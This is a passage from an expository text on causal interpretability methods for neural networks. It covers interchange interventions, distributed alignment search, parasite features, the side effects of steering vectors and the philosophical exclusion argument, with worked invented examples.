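4. Do the same to the network. Run it on 1, 3, 5 and overwrite the activation that supposedly holds S with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6.

An output of 14 is one piece of evidence that the activation plays the role of S. An output of 15 would suggest that the activation carries c as well, since 15 is the full answer for the source input. An output of 9 would mean that the overwrite made no difference on this pair.

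The France experiment tested only whether the answer moved towards "Paris". In an interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicts one particular output, often one that neither ordinary run produces, so the test is stricter. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs of base and source inputs on which the patched network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have imperfect IIA, in which case its solution differs from the hypothesis. Researchers who can retrain the network can also include interchange interventions in its training, which pushes it towards the structure they want. They then choose the variable in advance and need not discover it.

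### Distributed alignment search

Step 4 assumed that the researcher knows which activation to overwrite. The partial sum need not sit in any single neuron. Take an invented layer of two neurons that store S and c in mixed form:

n₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c
n₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c
output = −0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂

The output works out to S + c, so this network adds correctly. On 1, 3, 5 the neurons hold −1.6 and 6.2, and on 4, 5, 6 they hold 0.6 and 10.8. Here are the results of copying various things from the second run into the first:

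| Copied from the run on 4, 5, 6 | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1.6 | 6.2 | 9 |
| n₁ | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.56 |
| n₂ | −1.6 | 10.8 | 15.44 |
| both neurons | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |
| the component along (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14 |

Neuron patching never gives 14, so a researcher who tried only neurons would reject a correct hypothesis. The partial sum S lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the two stored vectors is (2.2, 4.6), and its component along that direction is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 5, which is the change in S from 4 to 9. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base vector changes S and leaves c unchanged.

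Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. Let h_b be the activation vector on the base input and h_s the vector on the source input, each with d entries. DAS learns a rotation R, a d × d matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length one. It rotates both vectors, replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and rotates back. If R_k stands for the first k rows of R, the patched vector is

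h* = h_b + R_kᵀ R_k (h_s − h_b)

In the example, k = 1 and R_k is the row (0.6, 0.8). The researcher chooses k and the layer. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

loss = − Σ log p(y* | base input, swapped coordinates)

where the sum runs over many pairs of inputs, and y* is the output that the hypothesis predicts for each. Afterwards the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

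The pairs (n₁, n₂) and (S, c) describe the same layer, and either can be calculated from the other. Changing S alone means changing both neurons. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) discusses a result of Spirtes that a causal system can have two equivalent descriptions in different variables, which suggests that no set is the "correct" one. The paper extends this result to systems of linear equations in general. For the adding network, the advantage of S and c is that the simple hypothesis is stated in terms of them. The neurons' effects are equally real but harder to describe.

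DAS also leaves part of the map unspecified. It finds where S is supposed to be but not which activations count as S = 4. It selects R only because R produces the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, so a high score could come from the network's own structure or from a search flexible enough to fit those outputs.

### How many hypotheses pass

Under patching, a network can match more than one algorithm. Suppose the hidden layer only stores copies of a, b and c, and the output neuron adds all three in one step. Overwriting the copies of a and b with their source values gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the hypothesis S = a + b predicts. Overwriting the copies of b and c gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as a rival hypothesis with the partial sum T = b + c predicts. Both hypotheses correctly predict the patched output for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either partial sum as a separate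 number.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many ways of matching an algorithm's variables to neurons fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both A and B" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough that they could take two such algorithms and try every assignment of their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA that could not be made any smaller, including some for each algorithm.

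They also worked in the opposite direction, looking first for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then for logic gates that fit the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from parts, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could do the task.

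Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and do not show that language models have the same problem to the same degree, but their results put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it disappears with size. They count two explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network. The second kind of incompatibility is often harmless, because a value computed in one layer and passed on to the next is present in both, and patching it in either place may work. Even two different algorithms need not conflict as causal claims, because "setting these neurons changes the output in this way" can be true for each. They conflict when somebody infers from "the network passes the test for this algorithm" that "this is the algorithm the network uses".

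For more flexible maps the problem is much worse. DAS uses a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction permits any invertible function from activations to a new set of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided four further assumptions hold:

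- The inputs can be listed one by one, as all possible texts can.
- In each layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors.
- In each layer, every possible answer has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for its layers to match the order of steps in the algorithm.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, where the swapped values come from other inputs. Roughly, it holds because the map can do the computing itself, while the network contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to output answers. Since every input produces a unique vector, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm on it, and write the intermediate results into the new coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return a vector that makes the rest of the network output the required answer, and the third assumption guarantees that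 one exists.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small network had to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), that is, whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With a rotation, the trained network matched the algorithm "compute both equalities, then compare them" well in the first layers and much worse in the third. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested that the two equalities are stored early on. IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

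They found the same with language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They aligned it even with the two smallest models in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, although those two can't do the task. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A perfect score with this kind of map is not evidence about the model, because untrained models get it too.

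### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In the same experiment with the largest Pythia model, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability over the course of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. The linear map therefore separates trained from untrained networks, as a useful test should. Sutter and colleagues write that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

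Whether to restrict the map depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored non-linearly. Non-linear storage had been found in other networks, such as small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These store the symbols in onion-like layers of different magnitude, which a linear map cannot separate. If a language model stored a concept this way, a linear search would miss it, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept plays no part. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the concept is stored linearly.

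Restricting the map may not be enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose someone then looks for a feature by which the subject's gender controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Neither English nor the model has such a rule, yet a map can pick a direction halfway between the inert neuron and the model's real number direction.

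Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inert neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and that the number coordinate is −1 for singular subjects. The model writes a plural verb when the number coordinate is above zero. The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter", so its coordinates are (−3, −1). The source sentence has "woman" instead, which gives (3, −1), a difference of (6, 0). Swapping the component along the halfway direction adds 3, half of the neuron's difference, to each coordinate. The patched vector is (0, 2), so a difference in gender makes the model write "are" instead of "is".

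The researchers call such a direction a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that only separates the inputs with another that only steers the output. Pretrained models often already contain directions that separate inputs without affecting the behaviour at issue, so no one has to add an inert neuron. The researchers found parasite features in real models for grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. This differs from the earlier kind of false success, in which a patch works through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, because here the steering direction is active in normal use.

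The patched direction does cause the verb to change, but "gender" is the wrong name for that variable. Splitting the direction shows this, because patching the inert neuron alone does nothing, and the number coordinate on its own doesn't vary with gender. A researcher who finds a promising direction can look for such a split, but in a model with thousands of dimensions nobody knows beforehand which two components to separate.

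### Demanding generalisation

Another reply is that a real variable should work on new cases. This is Woodward's criterion of stability, and it counts somewhat against the flexible maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. The map had learned facts about particular names. Their theorem also shows only that a perfect map exists, not that training on limited data will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

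But on untrained networks, the same flexible maps did generalise to new sentences that used familiar names, so whether a map generalises depends on which inputs the researcher counts as new. Parasite features can generalise even to sentences with unfamiliar nouns. If the inert neuron records gender correctly in every sentence, and the number direction steers the verb in every sentence, the combined direction will work on all of them. A failure to generalise is good evidence against a variable, but success doesn't show that the variable has the right name.

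Comparison with a random network is useful because it takes little extra work and catches cases in which the map alone produces the fit. In statistical terms, *Position* asks researchers to state their equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to pictures, recommends showing the whole class instead of one arbitrary member. For the network that copies a, b and c, the report would include both a + b and b + c. The paper's discussion also describes a trade-off. A set of candidate explanations has to be rich enough to fit the network, but if it is too rich, many different explanations will fit equally well.

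### Identifiability results

Causal representation learning tries to prove when hidden variables can be recovered. It usually assumes that some unknown variables c, such as the topic and sentiment of a text, produce the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c). Researchers prove that c is identifiable under certain conditions, meaning that a method can recover it up to harmless differences, such as the order and scale of the variables. This is impossible without extra assumptions, because many different sets of variables would produce the same data. The extra information usually comes from observing what happens when the hidden variables change in different ways.

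Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, what a researcher can learn about a network's variables depends on which differences the experiments bring out. Their main example is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers sentiment and topic individually if they vary separately across the pairs, but it recovers a mixture of the two if they always change together.

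Other results determine groups of coordinates but not the individual coordinates within each group. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) examine whether interventions keep their meaning in this situation. An intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value in one description can depend on the state in another. For example, two binary variables x₁ and x₂ can be described instead by y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂, which contain the same information. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying y₂ into y₁, and recovering x₁ requires both new variables.

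Zaghw and colleagues prove that this cannot happen as long as the change of description only rearranges values within each group, or moves coordinates to new places together with their labels. Such a change preserves every causal abstraction built on the groups. Any other change destroys at least one abstraction, though a particular abstraction may still survive. They also trained small autoencoders separately on synthetic data, and interventions on groups had approximately the intended effects when transferred from one autoencoder to another. In practice, it is therefore better to patch a whole group. If two sparse autoencoders split "France" into different latents, the individual latents are poor variables, but the set that jointly encodes the country may be a good one.

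The theorem assumes that an abstraction already holds, so it can't be used to find one. Other results recover variables, but these are the variables that generated the data, and a network isn't guaranteed to compute with them. Zaghw and colleagues explicitly allow for this by distinguishing the factors behind the data from the concepts that a researcher attributes to the network. For example, a model could be trained on texts in which topic and sentiment are separate causes and still use a single quantity that mixes them.

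These results narrow the choice, because whether a variable is the right one becomes a question about what varied in the data, which researchers can check. In the prompts about capitals, changing France to Germany also changes the national language, the size of the economy and much else that a model may have stored about each country. A method that learns from such pairs alone cannot separate the country from the facts that change with it. The researcher has to supply prompts that vary some of these while keeping the others fixed, and such prompts may not exist for facts that always change together in ordinary text.

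## Patches and steering vectors that change more than their target

A patch that directly changes only a head's output vector may still change more than the country that the vector represents. Philosophers and statisticians call a manipulation *fat-handed* if it changes other causes of the outcome besides its target.

### Pills with two ingredients

Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005), describes two forms of the problem. With I for the manipulation, they are:

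I → X and I → Y
I → X and I → Z → Y

If the manipulation affects Y directly, X and Y will vary together whether or not X affects Y, and Scheines calls this fatal to causal inference. If it affects Y through another measured cause Z, the experimenter can still check whether Y varies with X among cases with the same value of Z.

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, mention a pill with other ingredients that also affect recovery. As an invented example, suppose a cold pill contains a new drug and a painkiller, and patients who take it score 6 points better on a symptom scale than patients who take a dummy pill. The dummy pill controls for patients' expectations but not for the painkiller. If the painkiller alone improves scores by 4 points and the two effects add up, the drug improves them by only 2, so crediting it with all 6 overstates its effect threefold.

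Scheines would compare patients with the same amount of painkiller in their blood. This only works if those patients have different amounts of the drug. If every pill contains both in the same proportion, the experimenter has to make a second pill with a different proportion. A researcher who studies a network can make the equivalent, a second patch or steering vector, in a few lines of code, provided they know what else the first one changes.

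### Self-control and cookies

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* and a longer 2020 article, argues that interventions on psychological states are usually fat-handed, meaning that they directly change other states along with their target. Experimenters can't change one feeling in isolation. They have to use instructions, tasks and other stimuli, which affect several states together. For example, it is hard to make people feel that they have lost control without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety.

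Eronen and Bringmann apply this to research on "ego depletion". In a typical experiment, people who have just resisted a plate of cookies do worse on a difficult puzzle, and one theory explains this by saying that self-control is a limited resource that they have used up. But resisting cookies could also make people frustrated or less motivated, and either might hurt their performance on the puzzle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that depleted self-control is the cause. (The effect itself is also in doubt, since a replication across many laboratories found almost none.)

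Psychologists have difficulty checking how fat-handed a manipulation of a mental state was, because they measure mental states indirectly, through self-reports and behaviour. This problem does not arise when they manipulate something external, such as a drug or a sound, and record its psychological effects.

The same distinction applies to networks. Changing a word in the prompt is like changing the sound, whereas changing the model's representation of a country is like changing a person's self-control. Steering is also soft, like psychological interventions. Researchers can at least read every activation in a network before and after the change, but they still need a map from activations to concepts to say which concepts changed.

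### Features that share directions

Even with a correct map, changing one concept can change another if their directions overlap. Suppose a model represents "coffee" along a direction u₁ and "breakfast" along u₂, both of length one. Later components read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its direction. Let

u₁ = (1, 0)
u₂ = (0.6, 0.8)
u₁ · u₂ = 0.6

Adding 5u₁ raises the coffee readout by 5 and the breakfast readout by 5 × 0.6 = 3. Suppose the logit for "toast" rises by 2 for each unit of the breakfast readout and doesn't depend on the coffee readout. Steering towards coffee then raises the logit for "toast" by 6. A researcher who looks only at coffee and toast will wrongly conclude that the model's representation of coffee raises this logit. The manipulation violates I3 because its effect on toast goes through breakfast.

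Other edits can separate the two concepts:

| Vector added | Change in coffee readout | Change in breakfast readout | Change in "toast" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| (5, −3.75) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3.75) | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The vector (5, −3.75) changes coffee but not breakfast, so it is surgical with respect to toast. Its length is 6.25 instead of 5 because its second component cancels the overlap. The vector (0, 3.75) changes only breakfast and still produces the whole effect, so breakfast alone accounts for it.

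This correction becomes impossible when there are too many concepts. If the model also reads "evening" along (0, 1), the edit (5, −3.75) lowers that readout by 3.75. No edit in two dimensions changes one of these three readouts while leaving the other two fixed. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, but many researchers think they store even more features than that, which is called superposition. If the directions of the other features span the whole space, every edit that changes one readout must change at least one more. These extra changes matter for a causal claim only if they affect the outcome. Small ones may have no effect, since many neurons respond only above a threshold.

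A network may write a concept along one direction and read it along another, so the overlap between two directions is not always a good measure of the problem. If later components read breakfast along (0, 1.25), they get a value of 1 from u₂ but 0 from u₁. Adding 5u₁ is then surgical with respect to toast, even though the dot product of u₁ and u₂ is 0.6. Sparse autoencoders allow for this difference by learning separate directions for detecting and writing each feature.

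Patching has the same problem. A patch that swaps only the component along u₁, as distributed alignment search does, also moves the breakfast readout by 0.6 for each unit of change in that component. Training the direction doesn't necessarily help, because training penalises a side effect only if it makes the output differ from what the hypothesis predicts.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

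Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how precisely people can steer a language model with features from sparse autoencoders. They wanted to replicate Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet but had no access to that model's activations, so they worked with Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They used existing autoencoders for all 32 of its layers, each with 32,768 features for an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. Another language model had written a short description of each feature based on texts that activate it.

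They reproduced the basic results. In layer 18, a feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it at strength 2 changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. At strength −2, the model no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes from Brazil. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also did roughly what their descriptions suggested.

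One feature in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the word piece "coff". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Suppressing a feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also removed the word "exposure" from an answer about photography. Suppressing the layer 29 feature is fat-handed if the target is the concept of coffee, because it also affects the word "coffin", but it may be surgical if the target is the word piece "coff". An experiment therefore can't show that an edit is fat-handed until someone has specified the edit's target.

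The results also depended on the layer and the strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones. A tennis feature gave these completions of "My favorite sport is":

| Strength | Completion |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseball |
| 1 | soccer |
| 2 | tennis |

One of the many coffee features turned the margarita into coffee at strength 5 and into "a simple cup of hot tea" at strengths 6 and 8. At strength 8 the grammar also began to break down. A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon. Ronge and colleagues do not explain these off-target results. Overlap could produce them, for instance if the tennis direction also strengthens a general readout for sport, which at low strength favours the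 more common answer "soccer".

Whether a feature was active also depended on context. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

Five features in layer 18 had descriptions that mentioned coffee. To tell them apart, the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for drinks, and measured how strongly each feature responded to each list. The matching feature had the strongest response on only two of the five lists. A researcher who wants to intervene on "coffee" therefore has no clear reason to change one of the five rather than the others.

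Ronge and colleagues selected these examples and say they lacked the resources to be representative, so the results show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. They argue that even a few such failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. They recommend asking what changing a feature does to the output and how reliably one can predict this, much as regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing every detail of how they work. A doctor can use the cold pill in this way without knowing which ingredient helps. But someone who takes this approach can no longer claim that the concept of coffee caused the change.

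### How common the side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering vectors. They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, and made a steering vector for each by taking the average activations on prompts that express the behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that suppress it. They tested three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths, and a separate model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

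Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. About 64% of the variation came from a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse.

Not all of these side effects make the steering fat-handed. If a vector makes answers more thorough, and thorough answers admit more uncertainty, then the vector increases admissions of uncertainty through thoroughness, which I3 allows. The measurements do not distinguish this from a vector that changes both behaviours separately. They do show that overlap between the steering vectors is only a small part of the explanation, since measures of similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation. Overlap is also symmetric, so if it were the cause, steering B would increase A whenever steering A increased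 B. But among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. For example, in one model steering towards thoroughness increased admissions of uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by distinguishing how a model produces a behaviour from how that behaviour can be detected. Using only ordinary text, they estimated how the layers after the edit transform a vector, and trained a separate probe to detect each behaviour in the result. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A researcher could use these predictions to decide which side effects to check.

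*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on three small open models and found substantial side effects with all of them. Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests often changed its moral judgements, by up to 26%. Steering it to make up fewer facts moved its political opinions, by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. The study's standard procedure excluded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, so a check for general damage isn't enough to find changes of this kind.

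*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether steering controls a model better than a written instruction does. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. Another model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average, and a single 0 makes it 0.

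Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method, and finetuning, which continues a model's training on examples, came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than vectors made by subtracting averages. A new method that trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept was competitive with prompting and finetuning.

This doesn't make prompts better tools for causal research, because a longer prompt changes activations throughout the network and so isn't a surgical intervention. The scoring still helps detect fat-handedness, since a vector that changed only the concept would leave fluency and attention to the request intact. If a strong push towards a concept also makes the text incoherent, it has changed something else. But the overall score can also be low because the vector fails to bring in the concept, so judging side effects requires separate scores for the concept,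 fluency and attention to the request.

### What the controls rule out

Researchers who steer models most commonly reply to the charge of fat-handedness by adding a random vector of the same length and showing that it has no comparable effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left the overall score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers at about 3.22, while a vector for using analogies raised it to 3.94. The size of the push alone therefore does not explain the increase. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed their scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects they measured also came from the particular vectors.

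However, a random vector is a weak test of overlap. In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Adding a random vector of length 5 would therefore move the breakfast readout by about 0.08, whereas the coffee vector in the example moves it by 3. The random vector would leave the toast logit almost unchanged, so the researcher would still wrongly conclude that coffee causes toast. A better control is the vector (0, 3.75), which changes breakfast by as much as the coffee vector does and leaves coffee unchanged. However, the researcher can construct this control only if they already suspect that the coffee vector also changes breakfast.

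A single random vector may also have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure of social events in the model's stories by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at twice that strength. The intended vector still had much larger effects. At the lower strength, it moved the measure up by 23.70 points or down by 17.78 relative to the random vector, and up by about 17 or down by about 24 relative to no steering, so the choice of baseline affects which direction seems stronger. Using many random vectors shows how much such effects vary.

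*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors, and its results show that a vector can pass this test and still carry more than its concept. The steering vectors came from multiple-choice questions in which a letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour. On a scale that compares each vector with the random ones, the average effect was 4.94 with the original labels, zero with the labels reversed, and 5.49 and 4.71 with two other ways of writing the answers. We would expect this if the vectors pushed the model towards both the meaning and the letter of an answer, since the two pushes would cancel when the labels are reversed. The comparison with random vectors could not have revealed this without the change of labels.

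Another control is to subtract the vector. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. If the vector worked only by damaging the model, there would be no reason for the effect to reverse. But the effect on an overlapping concept also reverses, as when adding −5u₁ lowers the breakfast readout by 3. The researchers also tested whether the vector merely makes the text simpler. On creative-writing prompts that don't call for analogies, adding it produced longer answers with more analogies, and the answers stayed fluent. This makes simplification an unlikely explanation but isn't evidence against explanations they didn't test.

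The strongest reply is that a manipulation doesn't have to be surgical if researchers can measure what else it changed. In 2018, Eronen wrote that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. In a network, simple algebra sometimes suffices. Suppose two coffee vectors both raise the coffee readout by 5. One also raises the breakfast readout by 3 and changes some outcome Y by 16, while the other lowers the breakfast readout by 1 and changes Y by 8. Let a and b be the effects on Y of one unit of coffee and one unit of breakfast. If the effects add up, then

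5a + 3b = 16
5a − b = 8

which gives a = 2 and b = 2. Neither vector is surgical, but together they show that coffee affects Y independently of breakfast. This is the network version of Scheines's advice about a measured cause Z. It requires the response to be roughly proportional to the change, and the list of other concepts to include every one that matters.

When different steering vectors for a concept produce the same effect, that is some evidence that the concept causes it, even if researchers don't know what else the vectors change. Similarly, if two cold pills with different fillers bring the same benefit, the fillers are unlikely to be the cause. But two steering vectors made from the same set of prompts probably share many side effects, like two pills with the same filler. Vectors made from different prompts may share them too, since most of the side effects that Ong and colleagues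 measured followed only a few patterns, mainly the contrast between elaborate and terse answers. Agreement is better evidence when the methods differ in kind, for instance when a patch from a source prompt that changes only the country, a steering vector, and an edit that removes the country direction all indicate that the country has the same effect.

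## Whether a component causes a behaviour or is part of it

A steering vector can change other concepts along with its target, and a better vector can often avoid this. But no vector can change a concept without changing the model's activations, because researchers define concept variables, such as grammatical number, over activations. In philosophers' terms, grammatical number *supervenes* on the activations, meaning that it cannot change unless they do. Similarly, a network cannot perform a task differently unless some of its components behave differently. In both cases, it is doubtful whether anyone can intervene on the higher-level variable at all.

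### The exclusion argument

The problem comes from the philosophy of mind. A decision to raise an arm supervenes on some process in the brain, and if that process is enough to raise the arm, the decision seems to have nothing left to do. In 2007 the philosophers Shapiro and Sober argued that interventionism rescues the decision, because experimenters can test whether changing a mental state changes behaviour. Michael Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Woodward's 2003 definitions do the opposite and rule the decision out as a cause. (Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental states have no physical effects.)

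The argument applies equally to a network. Suppose a model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are", and a researcher has found a direction in its activations that seems to encode the number of the subject. Let P be the coordinate along that direction, M the number it stands for, and Y the logit difference between "are" and "is". Here are some invented values:

| P | M | Y | Preferred verb |
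|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | singular | −4 | is |
| 1 | plural | 2 | are |
| 3 | plural | 6 | are |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. M causes Y only if an intervention on M with respect to Y is possible.
2. By condition I4, such an intervention must be independent of every cause of Y whose path to Y avoids M.
3. M supervenes on P but is not identical to it. The number cannot change unless the coordinate does, yet 1 and 3 both count as plural.
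4. P causes Y, since overwriting the coordinate changes the logit difference.
5. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so P does not affect Y by way of M. P is therefore one of the causes that an intervention on M must be independent of.
6. Any manipulation that changes M also changes P. A patch that turns singular into plural has to move the coordinate from −2 to some positive value.
7. So no intervention on M with respect to Y is possible, and M does not cause Y.

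Taking P off the list of variables doesn't help, because I4 covers every cause of Y, listed or not. Woodward could weaken the condition to cover only listed variables, but Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, points out that this would allow ordinary confounding. For example, the experimenter might check the air pressure before setting the barometer needle. If the list contained only the experimenter's choice, the needle and the storm, the choice would count as an intervention and the needle as a cause of storms.

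Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He thinks that whether higher-level properties have lower-level effects is a question for science, so a valid argument that answers it from definitions alone must have a faulty premise.

A chip stores the coordinate P as a pattern of electric charges, and different chips can store the same number in different ways. P therefore supervenes on the charges just as M supervenes on P, and the same seven steps would show that P doesn't cause the verb either. Anyone who accepts patching results about activations therefore already needs to find the fault in the argument.

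### Woodward's exemption

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2015, replies that the argument rests on a mistake about what experimenters should hold fixed. They should control for other causes of Y, but not for the variables that X itself supervenes on. Baumgartner spells out the revised conditions:

- **I3\*.** Every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable to which X is related by supervenience or definition.
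- **I4\*.** I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y, except those on such paths.

Under these conditions, the path through P no longer disqualifies the patch that moves P from −2 to 1, so the patch is an intervention on number. Since Y rises from −4 to 2, number causes Y. The exemption doesn't cover ordinary fat-handedness, so if the same patch also changed the model's representation of the subject's gender, and gender affected the verb, it still wouldn't be an intervention on number.

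Woodward defends the exemption by pointing to scientific practice. A medical researcher cannot change whether patients take a drug while holding fixed which molecules they swallow, but researchers do not conclude from this that the drug has no effect.

*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) blocks the argument with a smaller change. It allows a causal model to contain only variables that experimenters could in principle set independently of each other. Number (M) and its coordinate (P) fail this test because no subject is singular at P = 3, so no model contains both. Weslake then requires I3 and I4 to hold in every model that contains I, X and Y, and P no longer interferes when M is in the model. Air pressure and the needle can vary independently, however, so some model contains both, and the careless barometer experiment still fails.

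Baumgartner's main objection to Woodward's exemption concerns evidence. One hypothesis is that number and the coordinate both affect the network's next layer, and another is that only the coordinate does. The two differ only in what would happen if someone changed number while holding the coordinate fixed. That change is impossible, so no experiment could distinguish them. Woodward's revised definitions nevertheless always favour the first.

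Baumgartner sees two ways to understand this preference. It could be a claim that causally idle higher-level properties never exist, but that assumes the epiphenomenalist is wrong. Or it could be a convention for drawing causal diagrams, not a claim about the world. Someone else could equally adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would remove number's arrow. Woodward answers that causal structures differ only if manipulations would have different results, so the two diagrams describe the same structure.

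For networks, Woodward's answer seems to be enough. Baumgartner grants that a variable poses no problem if it reduces to lower-level variables. We don't expect total cholesterol, for example, to do anything that HDL and LDL don't. Number in the example reduces in this way, because it is a rule that sorts a coordinate's values into two groups. Philosophers who think mental properties are something over and above brain processes cannot give this answer. Neither could someone who thought a model's grasp of number went beyond its activations, a view that patching could never support.

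Patching can, however, distinguish number from another property when the two would lead to different verbs. A direction that encodes whether the subject ends in "-s" would also distinguish "The keys" from "The key". When the researcher patches the coordinate from "The children" into a run on "The key", the verb should become plural if the direction encodes number and stay singular if it encodes the ending.

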